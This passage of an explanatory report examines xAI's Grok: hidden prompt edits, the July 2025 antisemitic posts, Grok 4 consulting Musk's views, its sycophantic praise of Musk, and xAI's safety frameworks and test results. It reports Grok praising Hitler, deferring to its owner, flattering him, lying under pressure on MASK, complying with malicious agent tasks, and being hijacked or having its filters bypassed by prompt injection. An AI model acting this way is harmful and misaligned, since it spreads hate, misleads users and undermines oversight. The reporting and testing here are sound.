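| About the end of November 2025 | The last known update |
| May 31, 2026 | No update for six months; an automated tracker rates the project's responsiveness "Inactive" |

The October figures are from xAI's GitHub page, and the last two rows are from the tracker SourcePulse. The open comments and edits matter because xAI had invited public feedback on every change. Some were surely jokes or spam, but a company that wanted the feedback would have sorted through them.

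xAI kept releasing new versions of Grok. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* gives that model a release date of April 14, 2026, and announcements from xAI (2026) show that Grok 4.6 was available by August. xAI may have run Grok 4.20 on prompts written for much older models, but more likely it wrote new ones and did not publish them. That spring, Willison wrote in *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"* that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory that published the prompts of its chat systems, so he evidently no longer counted xAI. xAI may have published an update to the prompts after May 2026, but by then it had already broken its promise to let the public review every change.

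Even a complete repository would show only one of the ways xAI can control Grok's answers. In April 2025, two months after the instruction about Musk and Trump became public, The Decoder asked Grok again who spread the most misinformation on X. Grok called the question inconclusive however the reporter phrased it, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Different search results could have caused this, but so could further training, which would not appear in a published prompt. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for transparency about these other controls.

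### Who was responsible

The best-supported explanation is that xAI had no effective review of changes to Grok's instructions. The company admitted this about the May change, and Babuschkin's remarks about February suggest that the employee did not need anyone's approval. After the February change, xAI had nearly three months to make approval compulsory before the next one. Weak review explains how the changes reached users, but not why anyone wanted to make them.

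A lone employee could plausibly have made the February change. Babuschkin gave a motive, and an engineer might well have tried to stop embarrassing answers about Musk in a week when colleagues were patching others. However, all of this relies on xAI's own account.

xAI was vaguer in its May statement. It did not give a motive or say that an employee made the change. Newsday and other outlets reported that an employee did, probably because xAI promised to restrict its employees. VentureBeat could not rule out a political stunt, a protest by a disgruntled employee or a failed experiment.

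The evidence that Musk ordered the change is circumstantial. He often posts about violence against white South Africans, and Grok had contradicted a post he shared the day before the change. Twitter's engineers had also changed a product to satisfy him in 2023, when they boosted his posts. Gizmodo pointed out that 3:15 a.m. in California was early afternoon in Qatar, where Musk was about to land, but this shows only that he was probably awake. Gizmodo acknowledged that there is no proof he was involved.

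A reasonable objection to this theory is that Musk had no need to bypass the normal process, since he controlled xAI and could have ordered a new prompt through that process. That objection is weaker if he wanted the change at once, because a rushed engineer might have skipped the review on his behalf. Babuschkin explicitly denied that Musk had any part in the February change, but the May statement contains no such denial.

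Gizmodo suggested another possibility, that workers saw Grok correcting Musk and wanted to tilt it in his favor. This would fit both incidents even if nobody ordered the changes. A second approver with the same idea of what Musk wanted would be unlikely to stop such changes.

xAI has never disclosed who made the May change, whether anyone asked for it, or what the inserted text was. It has not explained how that person got around the review, what happened to them afterward, or what checks it added. It could publish the text and the sequence of approvals without naming anyone.

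## Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 and the owner's influence on its answers

In June 2025, a month after xAI promised to review every change to Grok's instructions, Musk began publicly objecting to Grok's answers. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI traced the posts to old instructions that a software update had restored. This explanation is probably right about the trigger, but it doesn't cover how the model itself contributed or settle how far Grok's answers follow Musk's opinions. There is separate evidence on Musk's influence.

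### From the June complaints to the July apology

Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. The claim was accurate, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media." He planned to have Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge," adding missing information and deleting errors.

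On June 21, Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true," to use in training. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) found that some replies were plainly false, including claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. xAI has not disclosed whether it trained Grok on any of them.

Musk announced on Friday, July 4, that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly." That Sunday, xAI added two lines to Grok's published system prompt, instructing it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On Tuesday morning, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the first complaints about the new instructions.

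By then Grok was posting much worse things. An account under the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, had called children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists." When a user showed Grok a screenshot of a woman, Grok identified her as Steinberg and added a catchphrase that antisemites use about Jewish surnames. When asked what the phrase meant, Grok listed stereotypes about Jews. NPR found what looked like the source video on TikTok, posted in 2021, so the woman apparently wasn't talking about the flood.

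Andrew Torba, the founder of the far-right social network Gab, said on X that he was delighted. Under his post, a user asked Grok which historical figure could best deal with the "problem," and Grok named Hitler. In a later answer it endorsed camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler," after a video-game villain, and wrote violent rape stories at users' request.

xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that same Tuesday. In the afternoon Grok stopped answering in text and posted only images, and then it stopped posting those too. At about 7 p.m. Eastern time, its account announced that xAI was deleting the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X." On Wednesday, July 9, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please." He launched a new model, Grok 4, that night as planned, without a published safety report. The apology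 followed on July 12.

### xAI's account of the cause

The apology is much more specific than xAI's statement about the May incident. According to the text in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI changed "an upstream code path", meaning software that prepares the model's input, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The change added a set of retired instructions to that input for 16 hours. That period would have ended at about 3 p.m. Pacific (6 p.m. Eastern) on July 8, which fits what users saw.

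xAI blamed three of the old lines. It said it had identified them by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and running the system again to see whether the bad answers stop.

| Instruction | Where it was | What xAI did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that subjective media viewpoints are biased | Published prompt, from July 6 | Kept it in Grok 4's prompt |
| Do not shy away from substantiated "politically incorrect" claims | Published prompt, from July 6 | Removed it on July 8, but launched Grok 4 with the same line |
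| "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" | Retired instructions, never in the public repository | Blamed it and removed the old code |
| "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." | Retired instructions | Blamed it and removed the old code |
| "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" | Retired instructions | Blamed it and removed the old code |

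The last three lines look harmless, and probably were on most threads. Grok receives its instructions together with the thread, and both shape its reply. An instruction to reflect the post's tone leads Grok to answer a joke about a football team with another joke, but it also directs Grok to sound like a neo-Nazi when replying to one.

The line about replying like a human made this worse, because the humans who reply in such a thread mostly agree with it. The same line also barred Grok from repeating information already in the post, so Grok had to add something, and an easy way to add to a hateful post is to go further. The line about giving offense removed a common reason to refuse. xAI acknowledged that the lines made Grok "ignore its core values" in order to be engaging and led it to reinforce hate speech from earlier in a thread. Each new reply became part of the thread, so the next one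 had a more extreme tone to match.

To catch the problem, xAI would have had to test the system on hostile threads, which are easy to find on X, because a few trial questions about sports or the weather would not have revealed it.

### How well the explanation fits the posts

The timing suggests that the hidden lines were more likely to have caused the posts than the published line about politically incorrect claims. The published line had been in use since Sunday, but Grok began praising Hitler only after the Monday night update. Grok 4 also later used nearly the same line without producing similar posts, although it was a different model. Most early coverage blamed the published line, and xAI deleted it on July 8, which suggests that its staff suspected it too.

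The published line may still have contributed. Users were already complaining about a tilt to the right, and for those 16 hours the input contained both the old instructions and the new ones. If xAI had once used the old instructions on X without such results, something newer must have made them dangerous, either Sunday's lines or a change to the model. xAI has not said when it wrote or retired the old instructions.

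Musk's explanation that Grok was "too compliant" fits some posts better than others. It fits well where Grok chose Hitler in answer to a leading question in a far-right thread, and where neo-Nazi accounts worked hard to get it to recommend a second Holocaust. It fits the first Steinberg reply badly, because the troll's cruel post insulted Christian children and Grok itself added the antisemitic remark about the surname. Grok also answered a photo of eight Jewish men, including the commentator Ben Shapiro and Representative Jerry Nadler, with antisemitic rhymes, according to JNS's *Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content*. Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

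An instruction to match a post's tone can't fully explain hatred that wasn't in the post. Grok could have picked up the hatred from other replies in the thread or from a search. Otherwise, the model had learned the catchphrase and its target in training, which included data from X.

xAI insisted that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Musk undercut this on the day of the apology. In a post quoted by Maginative (2025), he wrote that several hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem, because "too much garbage" was coming in from the foundation model. The foundation model is what a developer has after the main training, before it adds a prompt. Even the July 8 statement, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), had mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved."

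The ablations can show that Grok would not have written the posts without those lines in its prompt, but they can't show whether other chatbots would have written them if given the same lines. Someone could test that by giving the same instructions and threads to several companies' models and counting the antisemitic replies. If the other models mostly refused, Grok's post-training was too weak to withstand a careless prompt. xAI published neither such a comparison nor the results of the ablations.

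Outside experts mostly thought the model itself contributed to the posts. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said a real fix would probably require retraining and called output filters and prompt edits "Band-Aids," according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. She also guessed that the update was an early release of Grok 4, which xAI's account contradicts. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised by the result and that models trained on unfiltered internet text don't precisely understand their system prompts.

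Most likely, the update set off the posts and the model supplied some of their content. The update also exposed a gap in the safeguards xAI had promised in May. Those safeguards covered employees' edits to the prompt, but in July an ordinary code update changed the instructions the model received, and xAI never called the update unauthorized.

### Accident or consequence

Musk's defenders can point out that other companies have had similar failures. In 2016, users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to praise Hitler within a day of its release on Twitter. xAI took Grok's replies offline on the day of the July posts, apologized without qualification and quoted the faulty lines, which it had not done in May. Nobody has produced evidence that Musk or anyone else at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, and the posts hurt the company in the week of a major launch.

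The Decoder called xAI's explanation a "flimsy excuse" in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. It attributed the posts to Musk's efforts to put his own politics into a model that would otherwise often contradict him. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact that a single sentence can completely change a chatbot's behavior, and that turning up its political incorrectness brings "a flood of politically incorrect posts."

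The update could have been an accident even though someone at xAI had once chosen every line it restored. Musk had spent weeks asking for a chatbot that did less to avoid giving offense, which made an accident more likely to produce posts like these. On July 12, he wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a "woke" chatbot and MechaHitler.

Within days, Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdogan, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over offensive remarks about Polish politicians. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that fights antisemitism and had defended Musk earlier in the year, called Grok's behavior "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic." Members of the US House from both parties wrote to Musk asking for an explanation.

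On July 14, two days after the apology, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same ceiling. The posts did not stop or delay the deal, but the Pentagon had presumably chosen the four companies before July 8, so the award is poor evidence of what officials thought about the posts.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

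Within two days of Grok 4's launch, users noticed that it looked up Musk's views before answering disputed questions. The data scientist Jeremy Howard documented this first. When he asked about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of the 64 citations in Grok's answer concerned Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news site TechCrunch got similar results on other subjects, including US immigration.

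Willison (2025) reproduced the behavior on his first attempt. Using a paid account, he asked Grok which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and requested a one-word answer. Grok's displayed reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts containing "Israel," "Palestine," "Gaza" or "Hamas," and a comment that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence." Grok then answered "Israel." When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine."

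Grok readily printed its system prompt and the description of its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk, suggesting that xAI had not told it to follow its owner. Willison's best guess was that the model could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used his views as a guide when someone asked for its opinion. In another trace, quoted in Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, Grok wrote that "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered" because xAI had built it.

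Grok's behavior also depended on the wording of the question. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, it ran general searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that Grok also did not look up Musk's views when asked for the best type of mango. These results fit Willison's guess better than a secret order to obey Musk, which would probably have applied to both versions of the question. The habit could still have come from post-training, where xAI's tutors might have rewarded answers that agreed with Musk.

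xAI called the behavior a mistake. By July 13 a comment in the published prompt stated that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the model was "in the works." On July 15 the company added an instruction, which Willison reproduced, that answers must not come from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI." A copy of the prompt in *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect political steering in chatbots, also tells Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to reject any vulgar earlier posts of its own that turn up in a search.

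The instruction could stop the visible searches but not remove what the model had already learned about Musk's opinions. That influence would be harder for users to spot because it involves no search.

### How prompt edits moved Grok's politics

The *New York Times* measured how xAI's edits to Grok's system prompt changed its answers. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, through xAI's paid interface for software developers. They repeated the questions with each system prompt that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Because only the prompt changed, the method separates its effect from that of new training.

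With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the July 6 prompt it named the left. Musk's complaint in June concerned the same question, and Grok's new answer was closer to his view and less accurate.

By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a *Times* passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). If the aim was to make Grok conservative on every issue, a general instruction to distrust the media was a crude method, because it doesn't specify a position on issues such as abortion.

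The version that xAI sold to businesses, which lacked those instructions, gave more neutral answers, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. But the analysis relied on known prompts, so it would have missed unpublished ones, such as the lines that xAI blamed for the July 8 posts.

In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and wrote that he would fix it in the morning. The next day Grok's answer was low fertility, one of Musk's favorite subjects. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) and Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* both describe the exchange.

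This is the clearest public case of Musk changing what Grok told people because he disagreed with it. Chatbots vary their answers, so two different answers prove little by themselves, but Musk announced this change beforehand, and the new answer matched an opinion he was known for. Brookings suspected that xAI had adjusted the model through further training, but the change came so quickly that a prompt edit seems more likely.

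Brookings also gave seven chatbots two political quizzes. On the 62-question Political Compass Test, Grok was the only mainstream chatbot to have shifted noticeably to the right since similar tests in 2024, but it still came out as an "establishment liberal" on the Pew Research Center's quiz.

### Extravagant praise of Musk, November 2025

In November 2025 Grok began telling users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. MobileSyrup (2025) also found it calling him a better fighter than Mike Tyson and a better movie star than Tom Cruise. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reported that posts with such claims soon disappeared from X.

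Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying "absurdly positive things" about him. Adversarial prompting means wording a request so that a chatbot breaks its rules. Some users surely tried to provoke ever sillier comparisons once the joke had spread, but The Daily Beast objected that many of the questions were open-ended. The journalist Jules Suzdaltsev had asked Grok for the single greatest person in history, and it named Musk.

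A general tendency to praise people would not explain why Grok named Musk in answer to that question. Something in its training, its prompt or its search results must have favored him. xAI had released a new version of Grok that week, so a training change is possible, but the company did not identify a cause. Musk probably did not order the praise directly, since it made him look ridiculous and he joked about it. An attempt to make Grok friendlier toward him, or less likely to repeat criticism of him, could have gone too far, as the July instructions did.

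### What later tests measured

The dispute over politics in chatbots continued through 2026. In early December Vice President JD Vance accused AI developers of pushing progressive views on users. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, replied that Vance had made a possible exception for the one owner "who's been caught doing it." Tests of Grok gave mixed results.

The ADL ran more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025 and scored how well each recognized and countered antisemitic and extremist ideas. Jewish Insider (2026) reported that Grok came last with 21 points out of 100, ChatGPT scored 57, and Claude came first with 80. The testers behaved like average users and did not try to trick the models, according to ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026).

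A model could lose points on the ADL's index for summarizing a hateful document without objecting to it, so a low score did not mean that Grok was still praising Hitler unprompted. The index also counted anti-Zionist material, and people disagree about how much of that is antisemitic. But the ADL applied the same definitions to all six models, so they are unlikely to explain why Grok scored 36 points below ChatGPT. The tests took place after xAI had removed the lines it blamed for the July posts, so Grok's weakness in this area did not depend on them.

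Grok did well on a test of political even-handedness by Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic gave each model pairs of requests, one from a left-leaning and one from a right-leaning perspective, and graded whether it treated both equally. Grok 4 scored 96 percent, just ahead of two Claude models at 95, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. A model can score well on this test and still give opinions of its own when a user asks for them.

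In June 2026, the *Washington Post* tested six models for such opinions by asking them more than two dozen political questions and limiting each answer to 30 words (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but even more of its answers were purely left-leaning. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 40 percent of Grok's answers were purely left-leaning, compared with 80 percent for OpenAI's model. The Decoder also reported that Grok took a purely right-leaning position on transgender rights, as Musk does, and suspected deliberate intervention. One matching answer is weak evidence of that, because many conservatives hold the same position. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which used longer role-played conversations, found that Grok leaned right and the other seven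 models leaned left.

The most lopsided result came before the midterm elections of November 2026. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, whom to vote for in 479 races. It asked each question three times with web search on and told the models not to hedge. News reports said that Grok chose the Republican 92 percent of the time and the OpenAI model chose the Democrat 97 percent of the time. Those figures leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a report from Taiwan, gives the full counts. Grok refused 375 times and picked a Republican in 952 of 1,437 answers, about two-thirds.

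Grok's Republican lean disappeared when search was turned off. In a sample of 30 races, it refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). The OpenAI model still picked the Democrat in 24. Parikh concluded that Grok's lean came from its search terms and sources. X appeared in 41 percent of Grok's answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent, and the site of the activist group Turning Point Action in 23 percent.

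The *Times* and Convovo results suggest that much of Grok's rightward lean comes from what xAI's software adds to the model's input, which was the prompt in the *Times* analysis and search results in Convovo's. Convovo also found that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens, perhaps 900 words, that the researchers didn't write and couldn't read. Parikh suspected hidden instructions, though the text could also be an ordinary description of Grok's tools. If the same text was there when search was off, it can't explain the lean by itself.

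Musk gave more than $445 million to support Republicans in those elections, but Convovo found no evidence linking his donations to Grok's choices. The consumer versions of both chatbots refused to recommend a candidate when asked the same question, so few voters would have seen these answers.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Wikipedia with those in Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model. Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. The most liberal politicians' biographies moved further left, and the most conservative politicians' moved further right. The study found no additional slant in the biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money.

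## What xAI has published about safety, and how outsiders rate it

AI developers publish two main kinds of document about severe risks. In a safety framework, a developer states which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a limit. In a model card, released with a particular model, the developer describes how it tested that model and what it found. xAI has issued four versions of its framework since February 2025 and at least seven model cards since August 2025. It has disclosed some unflattering results in the cards, but it exceeded one of its own limits within a week of setting it and has since removed every numerical limit from the framework.

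### The February 2025 draft

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, xAI and other developers agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next AI summit, in France in February 2025. xAI published an eight-page draft dated February 10. It applied only to future models "not currently in development," which excluded every version of Grok already available or being built. xAI promised an update within three months.

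The draft covered malicious use and loss of control. xAI used "malicious use" mainly to mean help with weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure, and it focused on events that could kill more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. xAI described its plans for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, as "not yet fully developed."

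xAI left the actual limits for a later version and printed examples instead. The last column of this table adds Grok 4's later scores, from xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

| Test | What it measures | Example limit | Grok 4, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Solving practical problems in virology labs | 15% | 60% |
| WMDP-Bio | Knowledge related to biological weapons | 65% | 87% |
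| ProtocolQA | Repairing faulty lab instructions | 50% | 76% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding mistakes in lab instructions | 20% | 47% |
| Cybench | Professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge related to cyberattacks | 50% | 79% |

Grok 4 exceeded all six. That would not necessarily have been a breach, because the draft's limits seem to apply to a model with its safeguards on. But xAI never set final limits for these tests, so nobody can say what score would have been too high.

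For the risk of losing control of a model, xAI's example limit was a lying rate below 50 percent on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. xAI also proposed four measures of what a model seems to value. In its examples, a model should not prefer outcomes that give it coercive power (a correlation below 0), and should have at most a moderate preference for outcomes that give it other kinds of power or spread similar AIs (below 0.5 for each). It should also accept changes to its values (a score above 0.2).

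xAI planned to make a "risk owner" responsible for each area of risk but did not say who could stop a release. Safeguards would count as adequate only if the model stayed within the limits, although xAI could make an exception when a release's benefits outweighed the risk. In an emergency, xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement, and it would shut down a system that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

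The three months ended in May without an update. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, credited the watchdog group The Midas Project with noticing this.

### Grok 4's launch and its late model card

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, with neither a finished framework nor a model card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that xAI said it had tested the model internally but gave no details.

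Researchers at rival laboratories objected publicly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless," and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible." Marks acknowledged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but said they at least assessed safety before a release and wrote down what they found. Because xAI kept its tests private, nobody outside the company could check whether the results justified the launch.

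xAI published the card on August 20, six weeks after the launch, and the results showed why outsiders had wanted one. On VCT, where expert virologists average about 22 percent, Grok 4 scored 60 percent through the developer interface and 71 percent in the consumer version. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and installed filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons. It also admitted that earlier versions of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity."

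With its safeguards on, Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand requests for help with serious crimes. This result depended heavily on the system prompt, in which xAI told the model to refuse clearly criminal requests and warned it about jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around safeguards).

xAI tested the versions available in August. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that xAI apparently added its instructions against misuse to the prompt late that month. If so, people who used Grok 4 in its first weeks had a less guarded model than the one xAI described.

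### The two limits of August 2025

On the same day as the Grok 4 card, xAI replaced the draft with a framework that applied to its current models. It covered the same two risks and set two numerical limits for releasing a model:

- The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal test that xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization.
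- It had to be dishonest on fewer than 1 in 2 questions on MASK.

xAI kept most of the draft's capability tests but gave them no limits, and it dropped the measures of what a model values. It set no limit for hacking, because outside testers had found its models weaker than human professionals. It set none for nuclear weapons either, arguing that governments closely guard the information and materials.

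The biological and chemical safeguards were more specific than before. xAI listed five critical steps toward a weapon, including acquiring dangerous pathogens and getting around export controls, and described filters that block detailed help with them.

The commitments elsewhere were weaker than in the draft. xAI removed the rule that safeguards were adequate only if a model stayed within the limits. It changed "would" to "may" in its commitment to notify law enforcement or shut down a system in an emergency. It kept the exception for releases whose benefits outweighed their risks, and it still did not name anyone who could stop a release.

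Six days later, xAI issued a card for Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model was dishonest on 71.9 percent of MASK questions, above the 50 percent limit. xAI did not mention the limit. It wrote that the result did not currently pose serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant.

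An exemption for programming models might be sensible, but a limit does not constrain a company that can decide, after testing a model, that the limit does not matter for that model.

In September, xAI released Grok 4 Fast, which could either reason before answering or reply at once. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate on MASK of 47 percent with reasoning and 63 percent without. xAI advised software developers who needed truthful answers to turn reasoning on and add an instruction to be honest. The instruction lowered the rates to 21 percent with reasoning and 54 percent without, and the second rate was still above the limit.

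xAI had written in its framework that it directly instructs its models not to deceive users, but it acknowledged in the card that Grok 4 Fast's system prompt had no explicit instruction of that kind.

### What a model could do and still pass MASK

MASK consists of 1,000 questions that give a model a reason to lie. A tester might have the model speak for a company with something to hide, record its answer, and then ask about the same fact neutrally to find out what the model believes. The model has lied if it has a consistent belief and its answer under pressure contradicts that belief.

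A model could therefore lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and pass. The average also hides which subjects the model lies about. If 400 of the questions involved a company's profits, a model could lie on all of them and on 60 others and still pass with a score of 46 percent, although nobody should trust it about money.

Grok 4.1, which xAI released in November 2025, scored 49 percent with reasoning, just inside the limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could move that score by about three points either way.

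MASK is also a poor measure of loss-of-control risk, which xAI chose it to assess. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that it "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment," meaning an AI that pursues dangerous goals of its own. A model could pass and still sabotage code a user asked it to write. It could also behave well only when it recognized a test, a problem xAI acknowledged in the framework.

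A model can also score badly without deceiving anyone, as when a user asks it to play a dishonest salesman and knows that it is acting. The limit was therefore too lenient about real lies, and it may have been too strict about role-play.

### The December 2025 version and California's law

Before California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, a company that exceeded its own safety limits risked little more than criticism. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

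xAI updated its framework on December 30 to comply. It kept both limits and both categories of risk but adopted the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or an AI that evades its developer's or user's control.

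xAI also added reviews before release, a review of risks such as "oversight evasion" before it used a model extensively inside the company, and periodic audits. But it made the risk owners responsible for the audits. They would be checking how well the company had handled risks that they were themselves supposed to reduce.

### The June 2026 version

The version that xAI put into effect on June 30, 2026, has no numerical limits. It covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, and harmful manipulation (using a persuasive model in ways that cause large-scale harm).

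These categories come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In 2025 xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. It called the copyright provisions an overreach.

The June version is stronger in parts than the earlier ones. xAI promised a full risk assessment of its models at least once a year. It will continue to develop or release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, a rule that previously did not cover development. Its security plans take account of insiders and state-sponsored hackers, while earlier versions aimed to stop only "a motivated non-state actor." xAI also acknowledged that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help with hacking.

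However, nobody outside xAI can tell what it considers acceptable. It refers to risk tiers, thresholds and safety margins without stating any of them, and it no longer names its tests. It also left out its earlier promise that employees could report violations anonymously without retaliation.

| | February 2025 draft | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models only | Current models | Current models | Current models |
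| Numerical limits | Examples only | Under 1 in 20 restricted questions; under 1 in 2 on MASK | Same two | None |
| Who approves a release | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| If a model exceeds a limit | Safeguards inadequate, with exceptions | Fails the release criteria, with exceptions | Same | No development or release if xAI finds the risk unacceptable |
| In an emergency | xAI "would" act | xAI "may" act | xAI "may" act | xAI will investigate, and "may" shut the system down |

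SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification when it materially changes its framework. xAI gave no reason in the June document for removing the limits. It could reasonably have said that MASK was a poor test, but that would be a reason to choose a better test and publish a limit for it. Without numerical limits, a regulator will find it much harder to prove that xAI has broken its own rules, whether or not xAI intended that effect.

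### Results in the model cards

xAI has used three tests in several of its cards. Besides MASK, they are AgentHarm, which gives a model tools and asks it to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud, and AgentDojo, in which an attacker tries to hijack a model that is working for someone else. Lower scores are better on all three. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the model with reasoning and the second without.

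| Model | Date of card | Dishonest on MASK | Malicious tasks (AgentHarm) | Successful hijackings (AgentDojo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 20, 2025 | 43% | 14% | 2% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 26, 2025 | 71.9% | 17% | 26.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 19, 2025 | 47% / 63% | 8% / 10% | 0% / 3% |
| Grok 4.1 | November 17, 2025 | 49% / 46% | 14% / 4% | 5% / 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 7, 2026 | 27% (modified test) | 30% | 33% |
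| Grok 4.5 | July 14, 2026 | 0.67% (new grading) | Not given | Not given |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | 1.90% (new grading) | Not given | Not given |

The Grok 4.1 card disclosed that xAI's earlier cards had wrongly described its test of criminal requests as multilingual, when xAI had evaluated only the English prompts. In the corrected test, Grok 4.1 answered 5 to 7 percent of the requests. It also gave in to users' wrong suggestions about three times as often as Grok 4 had.

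The same card has the best public evidence on the 1-in-20 limit, although xAI did not mention the limit there. xAI's filter missed 3 percent of direct questions about restricted biology, but 20 percent when the question came with a prompt injection, text meant to override the system's instructions. The model may still refuse a question that the filter misses. But anyone seriously seeking a weapon would try such tricks, and xAI had not said whether the limit applied when someone used them.

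Grok 4.20 was more honest than Grok 4 but easier to misuse. It complied with 30 percent of AgentHarm's malicious tasks, about twice as many as Grok 4, and a third of attempts to hijack it succeeded. xAI concluded in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) that the model did not pose significantly more risk than earlier ones.

xAI's explanation for a related result was that Grok 4.20 followed system prompts more closely. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok cooperated in 32 percent of the test scenarios, compared with 20 percent for Grok 4.1. Better obedience makes a model more useful to honest customers and dishonest ones alike.

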